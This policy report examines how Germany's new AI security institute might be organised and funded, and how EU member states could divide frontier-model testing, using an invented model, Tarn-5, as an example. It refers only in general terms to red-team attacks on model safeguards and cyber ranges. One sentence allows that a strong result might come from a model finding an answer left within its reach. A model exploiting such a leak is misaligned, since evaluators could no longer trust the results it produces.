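The Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported on 27 October that the German government had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding. The government intends to build the institute up step by step.

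Outside proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, according to Pralle and colleagues, which would give the institute funding comparable to AISI's £66 million. None of the proposed figures is a budget. The €250 million cited in German press coverage of AI safety is the maximum value of a framework contract for AI platform services, and the institute won't receive it.

Even with enough money, the institute might not be able to offer its experts competitive pay. German law has a "prohibition on preferential treatment" (*Besserstellungsverbot*), which generally stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Frontier AI specialists can earn far more at a company. Pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45% since 2023, according to an industry report by the payroll platform Rise that Pralle and colleagues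 cite.

Their preferred solution is a limited liability company, or GmbH, that the federal government owns completely. The model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which has had its own statute since 2023. That statute gives SPRIND two freedoms that a testing institute could use:

- SPRIND can decide for itself to pay above the federal level where there are compelling reasons.
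- It can carry 30% of its annual federal allocation into later years and move the money between approved purposes. An institute with €60 million a year could keep up to €18 million in this way, for example to pay for a large series of tests when a developer postpones a launch from December to February.

Pralle and colleagues stress that the legal form doesn't automatically bring either freedom. Parliament would have to grant both in a new law, and it might be able to grant similar freedoms to an ordinary public authority. As sole shareholder, the government could appoint the director, give instructions and demand information. These powers would keep the institute accountable to ministers but wouldn't guarantee that the public sees any results.

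The digital industry association Bitkom also wants an exemption from the pay rule. In its position paper, Bitkom adds that the institute will, in the medium term, need a legal basis for access to classified information. Such access matters particularly for cyber tests, because the BSI and the intelligence services may know about attack methods that no public benchmark contains. Bitkom would attach the institute to the digital ministry, which would have a clear lead, and involve the Chancellery and the interior and defence ministries.

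The opposition Greens want the government to go further. Their motion calls for more staff, money and equipment for the BSI and for turning the institute into a capable and independent testing body. The Bundestag first debated the motion on 13 November and then sent it to committee, according to its *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026).

Several regions have campaigned to host the institute. Saarland offered to help with the rent and pointed to its research centres in AI and information security. The government chose Berlin for the first phase and has not decided on a location for the second. Pralle and colleagues favour staying in Berlin, close to the ministries that the institute advises. The location matters less than the pay rule, which would make it hard to recruit in either place.

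### Can the institute be separate from the BSI?

The BSI is the institute's greatest asset. It did much of Germany's work on AI security before June and represented the country at an international meeting on AI standards in Seoul, so without it the institute would have to start from almost nothing. However, the BSI could also be an obstacle to access.

But the BSI also has enforcement powers in information security, and the Bundesnetzagentur enforces the AI Act. The government says the new institute will have no regulatory role, and the BSI has confirmed this. Pralle and colleagues doubt that developers will believe this while the institute consists largely of two regulators. A developer might tell the institute about a weakness in confidence, then learn that the Bundesnetzagentur had used the information to ask the European Commission to act under the AI Act. The Act allows a national authority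 to ask for this when it needs help with its own supervision.

They propose that the institute give the two agencies only general findings about frontier risks, without confidential details about a particular developer. That could reassure companies, but a complete barrier would be dangerous, because the BSI needs to know quickly and in detail if a test reveals a flaw in software that hospitals use. A better rule would send software flaws to the BSI at once and keep evidence about a developer's compliance in the institute. Even this rule will be hard to follow during the first phase, when the same person may work for both the institute and one of the agencies.

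AISI has an easier position, because no British regulator can stop a model's release and developers have less to fear from what they share.

### France's four-part institute

France set up its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, in early 2025. It is a partnership without its own legal personality. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* describes it as joining four existing organisations with different expertise:

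- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers work and protects the state's own systems.
- Inria, the national institute for digital research, has computer scientists who can develop new test methods.
- LNE, the national testing laboratory, has long experience of measuring products in a way that others can repeat.
- PEReN, a government unit of data scientists, helps regulators examine digital platforms.

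The French partnership combines specialists in security, research and measurement, which is a good mix for testing models. France already employed these specialists, while AISI had to recruit its own one by one. The partnership also avoids arguments about a new institute's legal form and location. Its weakness is that each member has its own director, budget and priorities. When a developer offers a model for two weeks, the partnership may struggle to take ANSSI's best people off their other work immediately.

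LNE works for the AI Office, so France's testing expertise already serves the EU as well. Sharing a laboratory saves money and spreads good methods, but a French test and an EU test of the same model might rely on some of the same people, which would make the tests less independent of each other than they appear.

France and Germany have begun to cooperate. Pralle and colleagues mention joint statements with France and Britain that place the German institute in an international network, and Germany's digital ministry said in August that exchanges were under way with counterparts in both countries and with the AI Office. Tech Policy Press argues that Germany must decide from the start which evaluations its institute will do and which it will leave to other federal agencies or the EU. The government has so far put off that decision, along with the others.

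### Why a national AI Act authority is not a frontier tester

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Every member state must also name authorities to enforce the Act, but these mostly supervise AI systems in particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications, so the EU will not soon have 27 national testing bodies.

The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) says it is setting up a "regulatory sandbox", a controlled environment where companies, particularly small and medium-sized ones, can develop, train and test innovative AI systems. Officials there help a company, such as a start-up with a program for reading X-rays, to understand its legal duties, reduce the risks and reach the market sooner. The agency also runs a service desk that explains the Act to companies and authorities. Neither service requires the ability to run a 32-step attack on a simulated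 network or to spend six hours attacking a model's safeguards.

Other countries have given the work to different kinds of bodies. Spain created a dedicated agency for AI supervision, AESIA, and Italy gave part of the task to its national cybersecurity agency, ACN. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority coordinates the oversight of algorithms. Of the three, ACN has the most relevant expertise for cyber tests. But a supervisory role under the AI Act doesn't give any of them early access to frontier models, and a country that wants a body to test those models has to fund one separately.

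EU governments had until August 2025 to name their authorities, but 16 of the 27 had still not formally done so in November 2026, according to the Greek news site ot.gr, which draws on POLITICO. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen a body. The Commission confirmed that the other ten had made provisional choices that still needed formal approval. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the states that are late.

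The delay is embarrassing, particularly as it became public just before the EU's leaders met in Dublin to discuss AI. It is a problem for people who want to complain about unfair hiring software. It makes little difference to the testing of frontier models, because the missing authorities wouldn't have tested them. The delay suggests that it would take a very long time for all 27 member states to build their own laboratories.

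### What exists and what is planned

The table shows the position in November 2026.

| Body | Status | Role in testing | Known resources | Known tests of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Exists | Can demand and test models under the AI Act | More than 125 staff in spring 2026, then 38 more; outside contractors | No public sign of a test under Article 92 |
| ENISA | Exists | Tests models for cybersecurity, without enforcement powers | Access to American, French and Chinese models | Mythos 5 since September |
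| Joint Research Centre | Exists | Will run the testing platform with ENISA | A platform that the Commission could upgrade | Its planned role is to host tests of cyber defence |
| Secure testing platform | Planned for the end of 2026 | Lets defenders try models in simulated networks | Existing cyber ranges; users bring their own keys and tools | Not yet due |
| EU evaluation capacity | Planned for 2027 | Will evaluate models for developers and the AI Office, without certifying them | To come from a Commission call | Not yet due |
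| AISI Deutschland | Exists in a first phase; expansion planned | Assesses models and advises the government, without regulatory powers | Draws on the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur; no long-term budget | The BSI had not tested Mythos by late October |
| INESIA (France) | Exists | Evaluates AI models and studies their security | Staff and facilities of ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN | LNE also helps the AI Office assess cyber risks |
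| National AI Act authorities | 11 states have formally named theirs, ten have made provisional choices and six have chosen none | Supervise AI systems in particular uses | Vary by country; Germany's offers a sandbox and a service desk | Outside their task |

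## How could testing be divided among the member states?

A member state can test any frontier model that it can lawfully obtain, but only the European Commission can use the AI Act to keep the model off the state's market. A national test therefore matters only if somebody acts on the result. That could be the developer, the AI Office or the state itself, which might act as a customer or to protect its own networks. All 27 governments face the same limits and compete for the same few specialists, so they have good reasons to share the work.

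### Who supervises models, and who supervises systems?

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, national authorities may ask the Commission to use those powers if this is necessary and proportionate to help them carry out their own tasks under the Act. Article 88 sets no deadline for the Commission to respond.

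National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the finished products that companies build on models. If a Spanish company used Tarn-5, the invented model, in a program that ranks job applicants, Spanish authorities would supervise the program and the AI Office would supervise Tarn-5. If Tarn offered its own chatbot based on Tarn-5, the AI Office would supervise the chatbot too.

The AI Office is responsible for the chatbot under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The regulation gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The Office also has sole responsibility for AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems made by the model's own developer, including those for critical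 infrastructure and for products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. If Tarn sold a safety system for power grids, a national authority would supervise it.

If a national authority suspects that a system under the AI Office's supervision breaks the Act, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months, a long time in this field, to reply whether it will act.

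Member states have a small share in testing. If national authorities have good reason to think that a general-purpose system breaks the rules for high-risk uses, they must work with the AI Office to evaluate it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*. But the main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. These evaluations will test compliance, such as whether a hiring program is accurate enough, and are unlikely to measure how well the underlying model can hack a company network.

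### Borrowing experts and laboratories

The Act offers national authorities two kinds of technical help, one of which comes from the AI Office's scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Every member state has at least one expert and no country has more than three.

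Under Article 69, a state can call on these experts to support its enforcement work, and may have to pay them at the Commission's rate. Under the procedure in Springlex's *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities* (2025), the AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request, taking into account how busy the panel is and whether every state can get access to experts. If it agrees, the Commission appoints three experts, one of whom leads the task.

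A state can use this help only to enforce the AI Act. A German institute therefore couldn't borrow three panel members for a voluntary test of Tarn-5 before release, when the institute would need them most.

The other kind of help comes from "Union AI testing support structures", which the Commission must designate under Article 84. They will test products and give independent technical advice to national authorities, the AI Board and the Commission. A national laboratory could apply for this role and serve the whole EU. However, the recital in Springlex's *Article 84 Union AI testing support structures* (2024) says the structures are meant to support enforcement "as regards AI systems", so it is unclear whether states could use them to test frontier models.

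### National security

National security is the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The AI Act doesn't affect the states' powers in this area under Article 2(3), "regardless of the type of entity" that a state entrusts with the work, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A government could therefore assign security tests to a civilian institute, such as AISI Deutschland, or to an intelligence agency.

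The exclusion leaves states free to protect themselves, but it doesn't entitle them to a developer's model. The Act exempts AI systems only where they serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so Tarn-5 would still be subject to the Act if an army bought a copy. In 2020, the Court of Justice ruled in *Privacy International*, a case on bulk communications data, that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

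### What can a state do with the result?

A state that finds Tarn-5 dangerous can tell Tarn, warn hospitals and power companies, refuse to buy the model and ban it from government computers. It can also give the evidence to the AI Office and ask the Commission to act. Under the AI Act, it can't fine Tarn for breaching a model provider's duties or order Tarn to withdraw the model.

A German law requiring every frontier model to pass a German test before sale would probably conflict with the AI Act, which aims to create one set of rules for the whole market. The Act's first recital rules out national restrictions on the marketing of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them.

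A narrower restriction on security grounds is more likely to succeed. Sweden's telecoms regulator, for example, barred Huawei equipment from 5G networks in 2020. A similar measure against an AI model would need a basis in national law, and the government would have to show that it was proportionate. A restriction on using the model in power stations would be much easier to defend than one that applied to the general public.

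### Five routes to a test

A member state has five main ways to test a frontier model, or to help someone else do it.

| Route | Legal basis | Access | Consequence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | A memorandum or contract with the developer | Before release, possibly without safeguards | The developer decides what to change | The developer can end it, and Washington can obstruct it |
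| External evaluator under the Code | The Code of Practice and a contract | Before release, for at least 20 business days in most cases | The AI Office receives the report | The developer chooses the evaluator |
| Expert help to the AI Office | Article 92 of the AI Act for models | Anything the Commission can demand, including the weights | The Commission can require changes, restrict the model or fine the provider | It probably can't begin until the model is on the market |
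| National security test | National law, within the limits of the EU treaties | Whatever the state can get by consent, purchase or national law | The state protects its own networks | The results may be too secret to share |
| Test before public purchase | Procurement law and the terms of the tender | The version on offer | The state can refuse to buy | It usually comes after release |

The American and British institutes get models through *voluntary agreements*, and the AI Act doesn't prevent member states from making their own. In particular, a member state should negotiate for the right to recheck the final version, a right AISI lacked with GPT-5.5, and for permission to share findings with other governments. Without that permission, a confidentiality clause could prevent Germany from telling France what it had found.

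*Working as an external evaluator* probably gives a state the most influence for the least legal effort. If Tarn has signed the Code, it generally needs independent evaluators, and the AI Office will see their reports. But if the institute embarrassed Tarn, the company might choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

*Helping the AI Office* gives testers the strongest rights of access. According to ai-act-law.eu, experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 must meet the same criteria as the scientific panel, including independence from any provider. For AI systems, the July amendments also let the AI Office appoint investigative teams from national authorities, if those authorities agree. The Office must share the information these teams obtain with the relevant national authorities. Article 92 doesn't mention national teams, so their members would probably have to qualify as independent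 experts to test a model.

*A national security test* lets a state fix its own systems without waiting for the Commission. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets the state withhold the findings if it considers their disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

*A test before public purchase* needs no special powers. A health ministry could run three competing models on the same cyber range, or have its experts attack their safeguards, and reject any model that failed. Under EU procurement rules, it must treat the bidders equally and set requirements that relate to the purchase. The ministry could also use the contract to ask for early access to later versions. This route is of little use for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic didn't put on general sale.

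Some of these routes conflict, because the Commission has to consider outside experts' recent contracts with developers before it appoints them. Suppose a Dutch institute tests Tarn-5 under a contract with Tarn that ends in June 2027. If the Commission wants to investigate the model that autumn, it might have to appoint other experts. The rule doesn't automatically exclude the institute, but Tarn would have grounds to object. Several states could solve this problem together by having some institutes work with developers while others stay available to the AI Office.

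### Four ways to divide the work

One of the four options below, a single EU centre, is close to a plan the Commission has published. The other three are sketches, based partly on arrangements the EU uses for other products.

Europe could test frontier models at a single EU centre, based on the Commission's planned evaluation capacity. The Commission says this capacity will build on "emerging AI evaluation know-how in the Member States", so the centre could be a consortium of national institutes rather than a new institution in Brussels. A developer would negotiate once and prepare one set of accounts for testers. The centre could also recruit enough specialists to cover several risks properly.

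The whole EU would share any weaknesses in the centre's testing. If the centre had poor tests for attacks on industrial equipment, other European teams might not notice. National intelligence agencies may also be reluctant to give their best information on attackers to a body whose staff come from many countries. How serious either problem becomes will depend on who runs the centre.

Each model could have one member state that leads its testing and shares the results with the others. For example, France could lead the tests of Tarn-5 and Germany those of the next important model. The lead state's institute would get to know the model well, and the developer would have one main contact. Other states could contribute individual experts.

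If developers could choose the lead institute, they would have an incentive to favour the least demanding one. If each developer always dealt with the same country, that country could become a bottleneck. The EU's data protection law has had this problem because it gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main European base. This made Ireland responsible for many of the largest technology companies, and authorities elsewhere complained for years about slow progress.

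A rota, with member states taking turns to test models, would be better, but it would need other states in reserve. Anthropic and OpenAI together launched three models on one day in September 2026. If France was already testing one of them, it would have to hand the other two to another state or let their launch dates pass before they had been tested.

Member states could specialise by risk. Germany's BSI could test models' hacking abilities, while France's LNE could work on making measurements repeatable. A country with a strong biosecurity laboratory could examine whether models help people make pathogens. This would make good use of scarce experts, especially in biology, where testers may need specialised laboratories and strict security.

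But dividing testing by subject could repeat the problem with Germany's split between security and safety, since a single incident can involve several risks and the institutes might disagree about which of them should handle it. Each institute would also be the only body checking its subject, so its mistakes could go unnoticed for a long time. Developers would still have to submit every flagship model to several institutes, so they would save less effort than it might seem.

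Interested states could **run separate tests and share the results**, with each getting its own access and choosing its own tests. No government would have to give up control, and one institute could start before the rest were ready. This arrangement would also be the easiest to start, since it needs little more than compatible confidentiality agreements.

Its weakness is that the institutes could easily repeat each other's work without producing comparable results. If France allowed a model ten times as much computing as Spain did, a higher French score wouldn't show that the French had found a more dangerous version. The states would need to agree at least on a common set of tasks and a common way to report the results.

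### How Europe divides the testing of medicines

The closest precedent for a lead state is the way the EU assesses medicines. A company with a new cancer drug applies once, to the European Medicines Agency. Every member state has a seat on the agency's committee for human medicines. The committee picks one member to lead the assessment (the "rapporteur") and another to provide a second view (the "co-rapporteur"). National agencies supply most of the assessors, and the companies' fees help pay for their work. The committee gives its opinion, and the Commission then decides whether the company can sell the drug throughout the EU.

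This arrangement gives small countries a real role, because a national agency can lead on one drug without having experts on every disease. It also ensures that a second team looks at the evidence. Both features would be useful in testing frontier models.

But the medicines agency has far more power over a company. A company can't sell its drug without authorisation, so it has to answer the assessors' questions. The assessors have up to 210 days for a standard assessment, excluding the time the company takes to reply. Tarn needs no authorisation for Tarn-5, and its external evaluators may have only 20 business days. Tarn can also change the model while they are working, whereas a drug company can't change the molecule without telling the assessors.

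Another difference is that medicines assessors mostly examine the results of trials that the company has run or paid for. The rapporteur system would therefore suit studying Model Reports better than running attacks on a cyber range. Two national teams could check a developer's methods and compare their conclusions, if the Commission appointed them as experts and let them see the reports. The Commission would still decide what to do about any problems.

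### Cybersecurity certificates and biometric systems

Cybersecurity certification is a precedent for dividing tests among member states and sharing the results. Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, ENISA prepares a certification scheme and the Commission adopts it. Laboratories in different member states then test products, such as smart cards, against the same requirements. A certificate from one member state is valid in all of them. National authorities also review each other's work, which makes it harder for companies to get certified more easily by choosing a careless laboratory.

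Smaller states don't all need their own laboratories. Under SOG-IS, an older agreement among European governments, some countries issued certificates while others only recognised them. A similar arrangement for AI would let Malta rely on a Dutch or French test without hiring ten specialists.

But a smart card is much easier to certify than an AI model. Its manufacturer submits a particular version, and the laboratory checks it against written requirements. There is no agreed pass mark for a model's hacking ability, and published test requirements could end up in a model's training data. The states could copy the shared methods and the reviews of each other's laboratories, but the tests could not justify a certificate declaring Tarn-5 "secure".

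The AI Act now contains a closer precedent. Some high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision need an outside assessment before they reach the market. The AI Office is responsible for this assessment, but the Commission must delegate the work to "notified bodies", organisations that member states have approved to check products. The system's provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the work from a body immediately if it does the work badly.

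For now, this mainly concerns biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. It shows that the EU has already accepted one way of dividing the work, in which Brussels is responsible, laboratories elsewhere do the testing and companies pay for it. The EU would have to change the law to require the same for frontier models.

### Would three institutes learn more than one?

Suppose German, French and Spanish institutes each give Tarn-5 ten attempts at the same cyber range, and each sees three successes. By the Wilson method, each institute can conclude only that the true success rate is probably between 11% and 60%. If they combine their results, they have 9 successes in 30 attempts:

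centre = (0.3 + 3.84/60) / (1 + 3.84/30) ≈ 0.323

half-width = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/30 + 3.84/3600) / (1 + 3.84/30) ≈ 0.156

The combined interval runs from about 17% to 48%. The observed success rate is still 30%, but a true rate of 55% now looks unlikely, although it was compatible with each institute's own result.

This calculation is valid only if the institutes use the same version of Tarn-5, tools, instructions, computing budget and definition of success. The runs must also be independent. In AISI's July tests, some runs affected others.

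There can also be a subtler kind of dependence. If the Spanish team writes unusually clear instructions, all ten of its runs may go better than the others. Statisticians estimate how many independent runs such a sample is worth with this formula:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs at each institute, and ρ is the correlation between two runs at the same institute. If ρ is 0.2, the 30 runs provide as much information as 30 / 2.8, or about 11, independent runs. The three institutes together would then learn little more than one institute could from ten independent runs.

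They should also compare their results before combining them. If Germany had no successes, France had one and Spain had eight, the total would still be 9 in 30, but the average would be misleading because chance would almost never produce such a large spread. The useful finding would be that the Spanish team had done something different. It might have found a better way to elicit the model's abilities, or accidentally left the answer where the model could find it.

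Even under perfect conditions, a larger sample is a poor reason to set up three institutes. At AISI's cost of about $85 per run, one institute could do the other 20 runs itself for about $1,700. It could also keep the tests identical more easily.

Additional institutes are much more useful if they use different tests from the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each team has a 30% chance of missing a serious weakness. Two independent teams would both miss it 9% of the time, and three would all miss it less than 3% of the time. If the teams used the same tasks and methods of attack, they would tend to miss the same weaknesses, and most of this benefit would disappear.

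The member states should repeat a small set of common tests to check that their laboratories get similar results, then spend most of their time on different tests. For example, they could use different cyber ranges or have different experts try to get past the safeguards. They couldn't simply combine the scores, but they would learn more about what the model can do outside one simulated network.

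### The costs of duplication

Europe can still support only so many different teams. If each of the 27 member states built a cyber team of ten, they would need 270 specialists. If each team spent three working weeks reading transcripts of the same short tests, they would spend a total of 81 weeks on a single model, and much of that work would be repetition.

Separate testing by each member state would also burden developers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026), a policy group in Washington, warns that companies may have to go through several inconsistent access and evaluation processes if Europe's plans diverge from those of its partners, and argues that this would delay tools that defenders need. The group is mainly concerned with differences between the EU and countries such as the United States, but its point applies even more strongly to separate requests from 27 member states.

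A common contract, a shared list of technical requirements and one contact for urgent problems would remove much of this burden, but engineers would still have to support every team that used the model. Supporting two or three teams seems manageable for an important launch. If there were twenty-seven, Tarn could easily justify refusing them all.

More testers also increase the risk of leaks. If each institute had a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account or a list of unpatched flaws, the chance of at least one such leak in a year would be about 3% with three institutes and about 24% with 27. The 1% is invented and the calculation assumes the leaks are independent, but it helps explain why a developer, or the US government, would prefer a small group.

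Secrecy creates problems between the states as well. A country may learn from its intelligence service how a particular group attacks power stations and build a test around that knowledge. Sharing the full test may expose the source, but partners who see only the score can't judge whether the test was any good. The institutes could agree to report urgent software flaws to the people who can fix them, share a general assessment with all governments, and keep the most sensitive methods within the country that developed them.

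### What small states need

Small states mostly need warnings they can use. Malta's hospitals can suffer the same attack as Germany's, even if Malta has nobody who can run a cyber range. The Maltese government needs to know quickly whether a new model makes such an attack easier, which systems are at risk and whether a patch exists. A score on a German test would be of little help without an explanation.

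They also reasonably fear that the large states will choose tests to suit their own interests. Small states could get some influence by sending staff to the testing institutes for a year or two, or by contributing a task based on a system they depend on. A small state can also be strong in this field. Estonia hosts NATO's cyber defence centre, whose annual Locked Shields exercise has teams defend simulated networks against live attacks.

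The AI Board, where every member state has a seat, is one place the governments could negotiate all this. Uuk's summary of the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026 mentions AI literacy, regulatory sandboxes, market surveillance and prohibited practices, but not how to divide frontier tests.

A mixed arrangement is probably the most sensible. The EU evaluation capacity could negotiate access and maintain a small set of common tests. For each major model, a lead institute would run those tests, while a second institute from another country would try its own private tasks and attacks. Specialists could join when a model raised concerns about biology or another subject that neither team knew well. The lead would rotate among institutes that had shown they could do the work, whatever the size of their country.

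Tarn would then deal with one negotiator and usually two testing teams. The other governments would get the general findings without each needing a copy of the model. This would cost more than a single centre, but a second team is worth paying for when a mistake could affect 27 countries.

Testing before release would still depend on Tarn's consent. The states could start without new legislation, perhaps by testing an open-weight model, which they can do without anyone's permission. Two institutes could each test the model, compare results and find out whether their confidentiality rules let them share what they learned. It would be better to discover a problem with those rules then than during the three weeks before a major launch.
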